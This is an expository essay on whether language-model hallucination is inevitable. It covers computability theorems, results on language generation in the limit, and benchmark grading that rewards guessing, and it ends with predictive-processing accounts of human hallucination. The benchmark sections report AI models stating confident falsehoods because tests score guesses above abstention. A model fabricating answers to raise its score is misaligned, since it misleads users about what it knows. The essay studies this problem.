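The last row defines a world by reversing the answers on the diagonal. Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on, so every model in the table makes at least one error. The correct answers are computable, because a program can run each model on the question with the same number and return a different answer. To make every model err infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to question n that differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question.

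The table can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all current language models. For any other program, one can build a table from that program alone. They conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated by larger models, more data, or a model's own checks on its answers.

The proof shows that for every model there is some world in which it errs, which is a weaker result than showing that every model errs in our world. Even in the constructed world, a program that computes f makes no mistakes. The theorem rules out a single training procedure that would succeed in every computable world, but no practical use requires one.

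The theorem also covers errors in general, not just fabrication. Each question has only one correct answer, the one f gives, so "I don't know" counts as an error whenever f gives anything else. Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* makes this objection and adds that errors in a world designed to contradict the model should not be called hallucinations. Xu and colleagues allow for abstention, but argue that a useful model must eventually answer some question from outside its training data, and that this answer will be wrong in some world.

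Xu and colleagues' practical examples are hard computations. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail when n is large. A wrong list is an error, but it need not resemble an invented court case. They also note that their argument does not cover errors on problems a model can compute. Recalling a birthday is such a problem, because a program needs only a table with the right entry. The theorem therefore does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

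### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it has practical consequences. They prove a stronger version, in which there is a single world where every possible program errs on infinitely many inputs, and they allow a question to have several acceptable answers. However, they argue that the probability of encountering one of these errors can be made negligible.

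An infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters, but together they make up about one in a million of the questions asked. A system could get all of them wrong and still be right almost every time.

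Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training examples can bring the probability of error below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up. Their proof uses a program that stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough examples, the stored questions cover nearly everything people ask.

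The method needs an enormous number of examples. There are more than 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and the requirement grows exponentially with length. Calculating in advance how many examples are enough also requires knowing how quickly long questions become rare. Suzuki and colleagues show that even a cleverer method cannot avoid these requirements without assumptions about the world. If the sample is too small, then for any method there is a world in which that method has at least a one-in-three chance of an error rate of 25% or more. They don't present this as a forecast for real models, because real language has regularities that a method can use. They conclude that when errors are a practical problem, they are caused by the data or the algorithm and can't be excused by the diagonal argument.

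That conclusion is sound, but the proof gives little guidance on how to reduce fabrication. The rote program never fabricates, because it leaves a blank whenever it has no stored answer. More data only increases the share of questions it can answer, so the theorem is about coverage.

Of the four claims, the diagonal argument supports only the claim that no system can answer every possible question correctly. A system that abstains on unfamiliar questions avoids fabrication in all the constructed worlds. Xu and colleagues also exempt systems that draw on external knowledge, because these receive information about the correct answers beyond their training examples.

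### What an error-free system must leave unanswered

Imamura's result of April 2026 concerns how much a system must leave unanswered if it avoids fabrication by abstaining on some yes-or-no questions. The main example is a formal theory of arithmetic. Some sentences have a proof from the theory's axioms, and some have a refutation, which is a proof that they are false. Others have neither, as Kurt Gödel showed for any consistent theory that is strong enough. A good mathematical assistant would say yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, and could abstain on the rest, but no program that always finishes can do this.

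Suppose such a program exists, and call it F. One can use a method that goes back to Gödel to write a self-referential sentence G that means "F does not output yes for G".

- If F says yes to G, then G is false. The theory can verify this by following the steps of F's computation, so G is refutable and F should have said no.
- If F says no to G or abstains, then G is true. The theory can verify this in the same way, so G is provable and F should have said yes.

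F fails either way. The provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, which means that no program can sort all sentences into two groups with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many sentences that have a proof or a refutation. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the answers by hand.

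The result depends on the requirement that the program always finishes. A program that may run forever can search through all proofs in order, and output yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and no if it finds a refutation. It never errs, and it eventually answers every question that the theory settles. On other questions it never stops, and a user cannot tell a long search from an endless one. Imamura shows that these programs face a similar obstacle on harder sets of questions.

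Some areas of mathematics do not face this obstacle. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any sentence in it is true. But such an algorithm may be too slow to use. Xu and colleagues include Presburger arithmetic among the problems that lead models to err, because the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

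Imamura's result sharpens the claim that no system can answer every possible question correctly. Even a program that is allowed to abstain cannot both avoid all errors and answer every question that has an answer. A deployed system could still avoid fabrication entirely, and the result sets no numerical limit on the share of questions it could answer. A program could leave infinitely many sentences unanswered and still answer nearly all the ones that mathematicians ask about.

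### Valid text and varied text

The computability results hold even for a program whose designer knows all the rules of the subject. Other research studies what a program can learn from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set this up as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the set of valid statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the program knows. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After every string, the program must name a valid string that the opponent has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on its answer. The program wins, or "generates in the limit", if it makes only finitely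 many mistakes.

A simple collection shows why the game is hard. Suppose the strings are the positive whole numbers. One language on the list contains every number, and each of the others leaves out exactly one. If the opponent has revealed every number from 1 to 100 except 7, the language may leave out 7, or the opponent may be saving it for later. If no number is missing, the program will never have proof of it, because at every step there are numbers it has not yet seen. No program can be sure of eventually identifying the language for this list. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this kind of identification is impossible in general.

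Yet a program can win by always naming the second-smallest number it has not yet seen. If 7 is missing, the program makes no more mistakes once 1 to 6 have appeared, because 7 is then always the smallest unseen number. If no number is missing, everything it names is valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single method succeeds for every countable list of languages. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it, the method selects languages that fit the examples so far and form a chain in which each contains the next. It then picks an unseen string from a language far along the chain. After enough examples, the true language is in the chain and stays there. Every later language lies inside the true one, so its strings also belong to the true language.

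The method is safe because it keeps narrowing its output to smaller parts of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes, when it generates too broadly, to hallucination, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They leave open whether a program could be both valid and broad.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most collections of languages, a model cannot achieve both validity and breadth. Validity requires that the set of strings the model could produce after training eventually contain no invalid string, and breadth requires that this set contain every valid string not in the training data. The result covers a large class of models, including those that predict the next token.

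The two requirements conflict in the number game. Suppose the opponent holds back 7. If the program keeps 7 among its possible outputs forever, it fails on validity if 7 is in fact missing, so it must drop 7 at some point. The opponent then reveals 7 and holds back another number until the program drops that one too. If the opponent keeps doing this, it eventually reveals every whole number, so no number was missing and the program excluded a valid one infinitely many times.

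Both requirements are extremely strict. In the number game, the simple rule of avoiding the smallest unseen number eventually stops producing invalid numbers and excludes only one number at a time, so it loses almost no breadth. Validity also fails if a model has even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an invalid string, and an ordinary language model gives every string some probability. The theorem therefore implies nothing about how often a model fabricates. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei later found a method that makes finitely many errors on any countable list of languages and still produces at least half of the target language. No method can guarantee more than half, because the program is not allowed to repeat the opponent's examples.

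The conflict disappears if the list of languages is finite, because a program can then eventually identify the right one. If the program only has to generate valid strings, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method for finite lists needs only a fixed number of examples. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this number doesn't depend on the target language or the order of the examples.

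A more practical solution is to provide negative examples. In the number game, labelling 7 as invalid would resolve the ambiguity. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with labelled examples of invalid strings, a program can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list. They suggest that feedback in post-training can play the same role for language models. Their impossibility theorem therefore applies to base models, which learn only from examples of text and must either be able to produce some falsehoods or be unable to produce some truths. A deployed system that has learned from feedback on its mistakes can avoid this trade-off.

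### A fabrication rate for every collection

In July 2026, Panigrahi and colleagues changed the game's rules to allow a program to keep making mistakes forever, and measured the share of steps at which it errs. For example, a program that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but the share of steps with mistakes shrinks towards zero.

This leads to a hierarchy of error rates. For any rate above zero, up to and including 100%, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which a program can achieve that rate but no program can guarantee a lower one. In one extreme collection, the opponent can prevent any program from ever producing a valid string. The hierarchy remains if they also require the program to produce a fixed share of the language, at any level up to one half. It also remains if programs may not repeat themselves, a rule that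 stops them from lowering their error rate by repeating a safe string.

The hierarchy of rates shows that a minimum rate of fabrication can exist in principle, but it gives no reason to expect one for the languages that a program can describe. All the collections in the hierarchy are uncountable, so they contain too many languages for any numbered list. The languages that a grammar or a computer program can define do fit on such a list, because the programs can be numbered. If the truth is one of those languages, the method of Kleinberg and Mullainathan makes only finitely many mistakes, and its long-run error rate is zero.

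"Finitely many" can still be a very large number. For infinite lists, the theorems give no general limit on how many examples a program needs before its mistakes stop, so even the positive results guarantee little about a model trained on a particular amount of text.

### A future that need not resemble the past

In each of these formal arguments, the correct answers stay fixed while the program learns. Bowen Xu rejects that assumption in a paper of October 2025. Xu contrasts a closed world, in which the questions a system will face resemble those it learned from, with an open world, in which the future may differ from the past and nobody can list the tasks in advance. Guo and Li's closed world is a different idea, which concerns unlisted statements.

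The paper sets aside errors that arise because the world has changed, such as naming a former capital of China, as outdated knowledge. It distinguishes false memorisation, in which a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, in which it extends a pattern to a case where the pattern fails. Xu considers false memorisation correctable in principle, because the training data are finite, but false generalisation unavoidable in an open world. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed at the same time every day because it always has been, until the day it is slaughtered. Xu supports the argument formally with "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learned rule is better than another without assumptions about future cases.

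Bowen Xu also argues that the usual remedies fail. A system that replied "I don't know" to everything outside its records would be no better than a database, because it should be able to work out 1 × 2 if it knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x. A separate program that detects errors must also judge new cases, so it will sometimes be wrong too.

The argument is convincing within its scope, but it applies to every learner, including people, and it does not establish how often a learner will be wrong. It also does not show that a learner that is sometimes wrong must fabricate. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is extending past patterns to a new day, but she does not present her guess as a fact. A system could similarly mark its inferences as uncertain, or answer the multiplication question and decline to guess a stranger's birthday. Xu's objection applies to a system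 that refuses every unfamiliar question, but most proposals for abstention are more selective.

Guo and Li's theorem shows that a finite set of facts can still be too large for the memory available, and that each halving of the false acceptances requires another bit of memory for every fact. False memorisation may therefore be as persistent as false generalisation in a model with fixed memory.

The open-world argument supports the claim that no system can answer every possible question correctly. It also gives a reason to doubt any bound measured on past questions, because future questions may differ. A database that answers only from its records avoids false generalisation, though its records can go out of date. Xu accepts that within a restricted domain, where new questions resemble old ones, more data and better models can greatly reduce errors.

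## The argument that fabrication persists because tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues give the simplest counterexample to the claim that every deployed system must fabricate, a database combined with a calculator. It answers questions its records cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does arithmetic such as 3 + 8, and declines everything else.

The theorem about base models does not rule this program out, because the program is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, where the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ, a program that makes no errors must have a δ of at least about 18%. The mismatch arises because the source often states a date for people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, while the program never does. Training on prediction alone would penalise that heavily, but post-training can reward it. Kalai and colleagues therefore need another explanation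 for fabrication in finished assistants, and they attribute it to the tests that developers use to compare models.

### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Under this binary grading, "I don't know" earns the same as a falsehood, and a short proof shows that abstaining is never the best response:

1. Suppose a question has m plausible answers, at least one of which is right.
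2. Whatever the test-taker believes, the probabilities it gives to each answer being right must add up to at least 1.
3. The likeliest answer therefore has a probability of at least 1/m.
4. Giving that answer earns at least 1/m of a point on average, and abstaining earns zero.

On a test that asks for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers, a model that guesses will get about ten right and state about 3,640 falsehoods. A model that abstains will state no falsehoods but score zero, so it will rank below the guessing model on accuracy. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

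However, the gain from guessing can be tiny, because it equals the probability of being right. Guessing strangers' birthdays adds about 0.27 points per 100 questions, while guessing with a 40% chance of being right adds 40. Binary grading therefore rewards answering when half sure much more than inventing a date from nothing, but a model that learns a general habit of answering will do both.

Test scores affect a model only if people act on them. OpenAI accepts in its summary of the research that evaluations do not directly cause fabrication. The argument is that developers consult scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a method that reduces fabrication but also lowers accuracy appears to make the model worse. Scores influence the model more directly when developers also use a benchmark as the reward in reinforcement learning, a case that *The Missing "I Don't Know"*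 (2026) discusses.

### A survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Nine used it and gave no credit for "I don't know". Some of the nine are multiple-choice exams with no option to abstain. Another, SWE-bench, runs tests on the model's solutions to software problems, so a faulty program and an admission of uncertainty both score zero.

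The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Even here, "I don't know" may score lower than a partly false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure fabrication, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

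Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do reward abstention. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that one can't know. But it appears on a separate safety leaderboard, and Kalai and colleagues argue that attention goes to a few headline results. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* later checked four other prominent benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and found that none rewards abstention. It also qualifies the proof by noting that random guessing raises the expected score on a multiple-choice test, but on an open-ended test guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

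A test that counts errors and abstentions separately can still reward guessing if developers report only its accuracy. They often do this with SimpleQA, contrary to what Wei and colleagues intended.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The preprint calls this an explicit confidence target, and the *Nature* version calls it an open rubric. For a chosen target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score

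p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. The table applies four targets to one question on which the model is 60% confident.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | answer |
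| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | abstain |

The preprint misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. An equivalent scheme has no penalties and gives t points for abstaining. At a target of 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75 points, more than the expected 0.6 points from answering.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT once did. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add that penalties should be built into the benchmarks people already watch, because a separate test for fabrication cannot outweigh many tests that reward guessing. They also propose stating the penalty in the prompt.

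Stating the penalty matters because no single level of caution suits every purpose. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could be dangerous. If a test doesn't state its penalty, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the scoring rule. Once the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds the target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's errors at different targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

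### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a method that reduces fabrication. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

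The table shows the results for questions that did not mention scoring. Each cell gives the figure without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
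| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Among the answers GPT-5 gave, the share that were wrong fell from about 47% to 25%, so the check did much better than withholding answers at random. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

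The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, for example from 18 to 30 for GPT-5. Every score also rose by one or two points when the instructions said there was no penalty, but this gain came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

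Stating the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated target rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still answered too often without the check. Their scores were negative, so each would have done better by never answering. An instruction can therefore make a model more cautious but still leave it overconfident.

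An earlier comparison between two OpenAI models shows how accuracy can hide a large difference in fabrication. OpenAI published these SimpleQA results in September 2025:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini would score −51.

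For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with and without an instruction to guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions. This suggests that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from caution rather than from more limited knowledge.

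These experiments show that accuracy scores penalise caution, but they do not measure how strongly those scores influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so developers can resist the pressure to build models that guess.

### Two statements about inevitability

In its summary, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." In November 2026, Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers behind the work, appeared to say the opposite in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*: "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset."

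The two statements are about different systems. Vempala's reason, that a model is calibrated to limited data, is the premise of the theorem about base models. OpenAI's reason, that a model can abstain, applies to a deployed system, which need not remain calibrated. Vempala drew the same distinction in a December 2025 talk, saying that pretraining provably encourages hallucination but that in principle nothing prevents post-training from reducing it to zero. His later remark that a model with incomplete information may "have to guess" holds only for a model that cannot or does not abstain.

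Neither statement establishes how low the rate can go at a useful level of coverage. The database program doesn't help answer this, because it declines nearly everything people ask a chatbot, including any request to write or explain something. Kalai and colleagues can reply that one example is enough to refute a claim about all systems, and that the theorem on coverage sets no numerical limit. But the counterexample gives no reason to think that a general-purpose assistant could bring its rate close to zero.

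### Whether better tests would be enough

Pressure to guess comes from users and computing costs as well as leaderboards. In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. The consistency check, for example, needs two answers and a comparison, while a guess needs one answer. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of both, but checking would still cost more.

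Training can introduce the same preference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate responses for reinforcement learning often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model, which learns to imitate those ratings, can give a plausible fabrication a higher score than an admission of ignorance. Changing public benchmarks would not remove this preference.

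This objection weakens the proposed remedy more than the diagnosis. If customers and raters reward guessing, fabrication is still a result of incentives, but more people have to change what they reward. Abstention may also inconvenience users less than the experiments suggest. gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate comes from questions chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't show that the model would decline half of all requests, which would make it hard to sell. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model that learned to respect stated targets would still have to infer the right level of caution in ordinary use.

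Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the claim that fabrication persists because tests reward guessing. They argue that a transformer must always produce some continuation, and that its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world. On their view, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, and no reward can teach a model when to use it. They accept that incentives may reduce guessing but think that only an external system that checks claims can eliminate fabrication.

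A transformer must always continue the text, but it can still abstain, because "I don't know" is a continuation too. The results for GPT-5-mini suggest that it often abstains on the right questions. When free to abstain, the model was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the test, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Such a gap would be very unlikely if its abstentions were unrelated to what it could answer. This does not settle whether the model has knowledge in the sense that Ackermann and Emanuilov intend, but rewarding abstention requires only a signal that separates likely errors from likely successes.

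### False beliefs held with confidence

Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination as an error in a model's internal picture of the world, raise a different objection: abstaining removes the fabrication but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Their example is a program that is filling in a web form for someone but has no "Submit" button in its picture of the page. If the program is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to finish the task, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent.

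The problem is worse when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Another of the paper's examples is a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. If the model is 95% confident in Murakami and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, its expected score for answering is still 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it answers and loses 9 points. No rule about when to answer can prevent this, because the model applies the rule using its mistaken confidence.

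Kalai and colleagues' proposal offers a partial reply. Penalizing wrong answers cannot correct a particular false belief, but it can show that a model is often wrong when it is confident, as the negative scores on SimpleQA did. Developers can then choose a better model or train on similar scores, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), where changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, then at a confidence target of 0.9, no more than about 10% of its answers would be wrong on average. This would limit fabrication without eliminating it, and lowering the limit further would require answering fewer questions or improving the model's knowledge.

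Liu and colleagues agree that abstention and better calibration help. Better tests would mainly reduce errors that their definition excludes, where a model sounds confident even though it represents its own uncertainty.

The SimpleQA experiment roughly indicates how many errors are harder to remove. After the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave about a third as many wrong answers as before. Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined about a third of the questions without the check, gave about two thirds as many. The remaining errors were usually cases where the model had given the same wrong answer twice. Some of these answers may have been the model's most likely guesses rather than settled beliefs, but a system that abstains only when its answers disagree cannot catch either kind.

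## How predictive processing explains what brains get right and what they invent

Comparing two answers cannot expose an error that both contain. Predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, centres on a different check, in which signals from the world correct what the brain generates. In these theories, seeing and hearing are forms of prediction, and false perceptions come from the same process when it gets too little correction.

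### Prediction error and precision

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye, so the brain has to work out which is there. According to predictive processing, it does this with a generative model, which is learned knowledge it can use to generate the signals a given object would cause. The brain guesses a cause, generates the signals it would expect from that cause, and compares them with the signals that arrive. The difference is the prediction error, and the brain revises its guess to reduce this error.

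In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built this idea into a simulated network for vision. Each level of the network sends a prediction to the level below, which sends back only what the prediction missed. After training on natural images, some of the network's units behaved like cells in the visual cortex that respond strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher level predicts the long bar well and little error remains.

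The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the scheme to the whole cortex and later to action, because an animal can also reduce prediction errors by moving until its senses match its expectations. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy developed it into a general account of the mind, Clark in a 2013 article and Hohwy in *The Predictive Mind*.

A brain that corrected every error in full would chase every flicker of noise. The theory therefore gives each signal a precision, which is its reliability and, in the mathematics, the inverse of its variance. Suppose that a woman enters a familiar room expecting a chair 200 cm away, with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Her eyes put it at 260 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If both uncertainties follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, her best estimate is

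estimate = prior + w × (signal − prior)

where w is the signal's precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. The signal's precision is 1/10², or 0.01, and the prior's is 1/20², or 0.0025, so w is 0.8. The prediction error is 60 cm, and the estimate moves 48 cm towards the signal, to 248 cm.

The brain need not calculate this formula directly. In Friston's models, the guess keeps shifting until the errors, each weighted by its precision, balance. At 248 cm, the signal is 12 cm away with a precision of 0.01, and the prior is 48 cm away with a precision of 0.0025. Multiplying distance by precision gives 0.12 for both, so the guess stops moving.

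If the light fades, the signal becomes less precise and the estimate drifts back to the prior.

| Light | Standard deviation of the signal | Weight w | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 10 cm | 0.8 | 248 cm | 8.9 cm |
| Dusk | 20 cm | 0.5 | 230 cm | 14.1 cm |
| Near-darkness | 60 cm | 0.1 | 206 cm | 19.0 cm |
| None | no signal | 0 | 200 cm | 20.0 cm |

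People behave roughly like this. *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli* summarises earlier experiments in which observers relied more on their expectations as the sensory data became less informative. Relying on the prior in the dark is also sensible, and the last column shows that the estimate becomes less certain as it drifts.

Errors become serious when the brain misjudges the precision of an expectation or a signal. If the woman's expectation had an unjustifiably small standard deviation of 5 cm, then even in daylight w would be 0.2. She would place the chair at 212 cm with a standard deiation of only 4.5 cm, making her estimate further from what her eyes indicate and her confidence in it greater. She would also reach 212 cm if her expectation were normal but her brain treated the daylight signal as having a standard deviation of 40 cm. *Active Inference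 and Auditory Hallucinations* applies both possibilities to people who hear voices. Their brains may hold too precise an expectation of a voice, or may assign too little precision to the silence that contradicts it.

### Perception as controlled hallucination

The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls ordinary perception a "controlled hallucination". He means that the brain's own predictions supply the contents of experience, as they do in a hallucination, while prediction errors from the senses keep those contents tied to the world. On this view, people hallucinate in the ordinary sense when prediction errors no longer keep their perceptions tied to the world. The phrase does not imply that perceived objects are unreal or that people can perceive whatever they like.

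In its strongest form, the theory holds that the brain's generative model never stops running. Seeing, dreaming, imagining and hallucinating all use this one model and differ in how tightly error signals constrain it. An accurate perceiver therefore generates as much as a hallucinating one, but a steady supply of error signals, weighted with roughly the right precision, keeps her accurate. The rival view is that the brain builds perceptions up from sensory input and generates images only on special occasions, such as in dreams. Both views can explain why someone sees a chair in front of her, so the more informative evidence comes from people whose input is missing or misleading.

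### Images after the loss of sight

Some people who lose their sight develop Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which they may see people in elaborate costumes, animals or whole scenes that are not there. These hallucinations last from seconds to hours. The people who have them have no psychiatric illness and usually realise that the images are unreal. Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, report that about 15% of visually impaired patients have complex hallucinations like these and about half have simpler ones, such as flashes and dots. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (2026) gives an estimate that around 20% of people with moderate to severe sight loss have the syndrome.

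Reichert and his co-authors built a simulation to find out how a healthy visual system could produce such images. Their network had an input layer and three further layers. Each unit switched on or off at random, with a probability that depended on its neighbours. The network learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits or, in a separate version, of squares and triangles. This type of network can run in both directions, recognising an image or generating one.

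They then added homeostasis, a process by which real neurons keep their activity near a normal level. Each unit became more excitable if its average activity fell below what it had been during normal viewing. At first this helped. When the researchers blacked out 65% of the pixels in each image, the network's activity dropped and it could no longer classify the images well. As its units adapted, its performance returned almost to the original level.

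With completely blank input, the same adjustment produced hallucinations. The network stayed silent for a while, then well-formed digits or shapes abruptly appeared in its internal states. Patients who suddenly lose their sight can also go hours to days before hallucinating, about as long as homeostatic changes in neurons take. When the researchers blanked only the top half of the input, the hallucinated shapes stayed in that half and were mostly small ones that fitted there. Some patients likewise see images only in the damaged part of their visual field, although reports conflict.

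The network could hallucinate even when its input was clear. When shown one unchanging image for a long time, it at first represented the image correctly but later represented objects that were not in it. Modestly increasing the input's influence over the higher layers made the representation match the image again. Reichert and colleagues suggest that the brain chemical acetylcholine has a similar effect, which could explain why many patients hallucinate when they are drowsy.

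These results support the claim that a healthy brain contains a model able to generate detailed images without input. They are weaker evidence about prediction errors, because the network has no units that compute them. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (2026) connects the two accounts by proposing that sight loss makes visual signals less precise and that neurons respond by becoming more excitable. The prevalence data show that most people with impaired sight never see costumed figures, so lost input alone is not enough to cause such hallucinations.

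### Hearing absent tones

Researchers can also induce hallucinations in people with normal senses by teaching them what to expect. The psychologist Douglas Ellson did this in the 1940s, and *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) repeated the procedure with brain scans and a mathematical model. The 59 participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. Early in the 360 trials, a barely audible tone usually accompanied the checkerboard. Later, the tone was often weaker or missing. The researchers counted a conditioned hallucination each time a participant reported a tone when only noise had played.

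The researchers compared four groups to separate the effects of hearing voices from those of illness. Fifteen participants had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness without voices, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 had neither. All four groups reported hearing tones that were not played, but people who heard voices in daily life did so more often and more confidently, whether or not they had a diagnosis. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or very faint, which is when the prior should matter most according to the theory.

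The mathematical model estimated how much weight each person gave to expectation relative to sound, where 1 means equal weight. Voice-hearers had higher values, again regardless of diagnosis. Participants with psychosis were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

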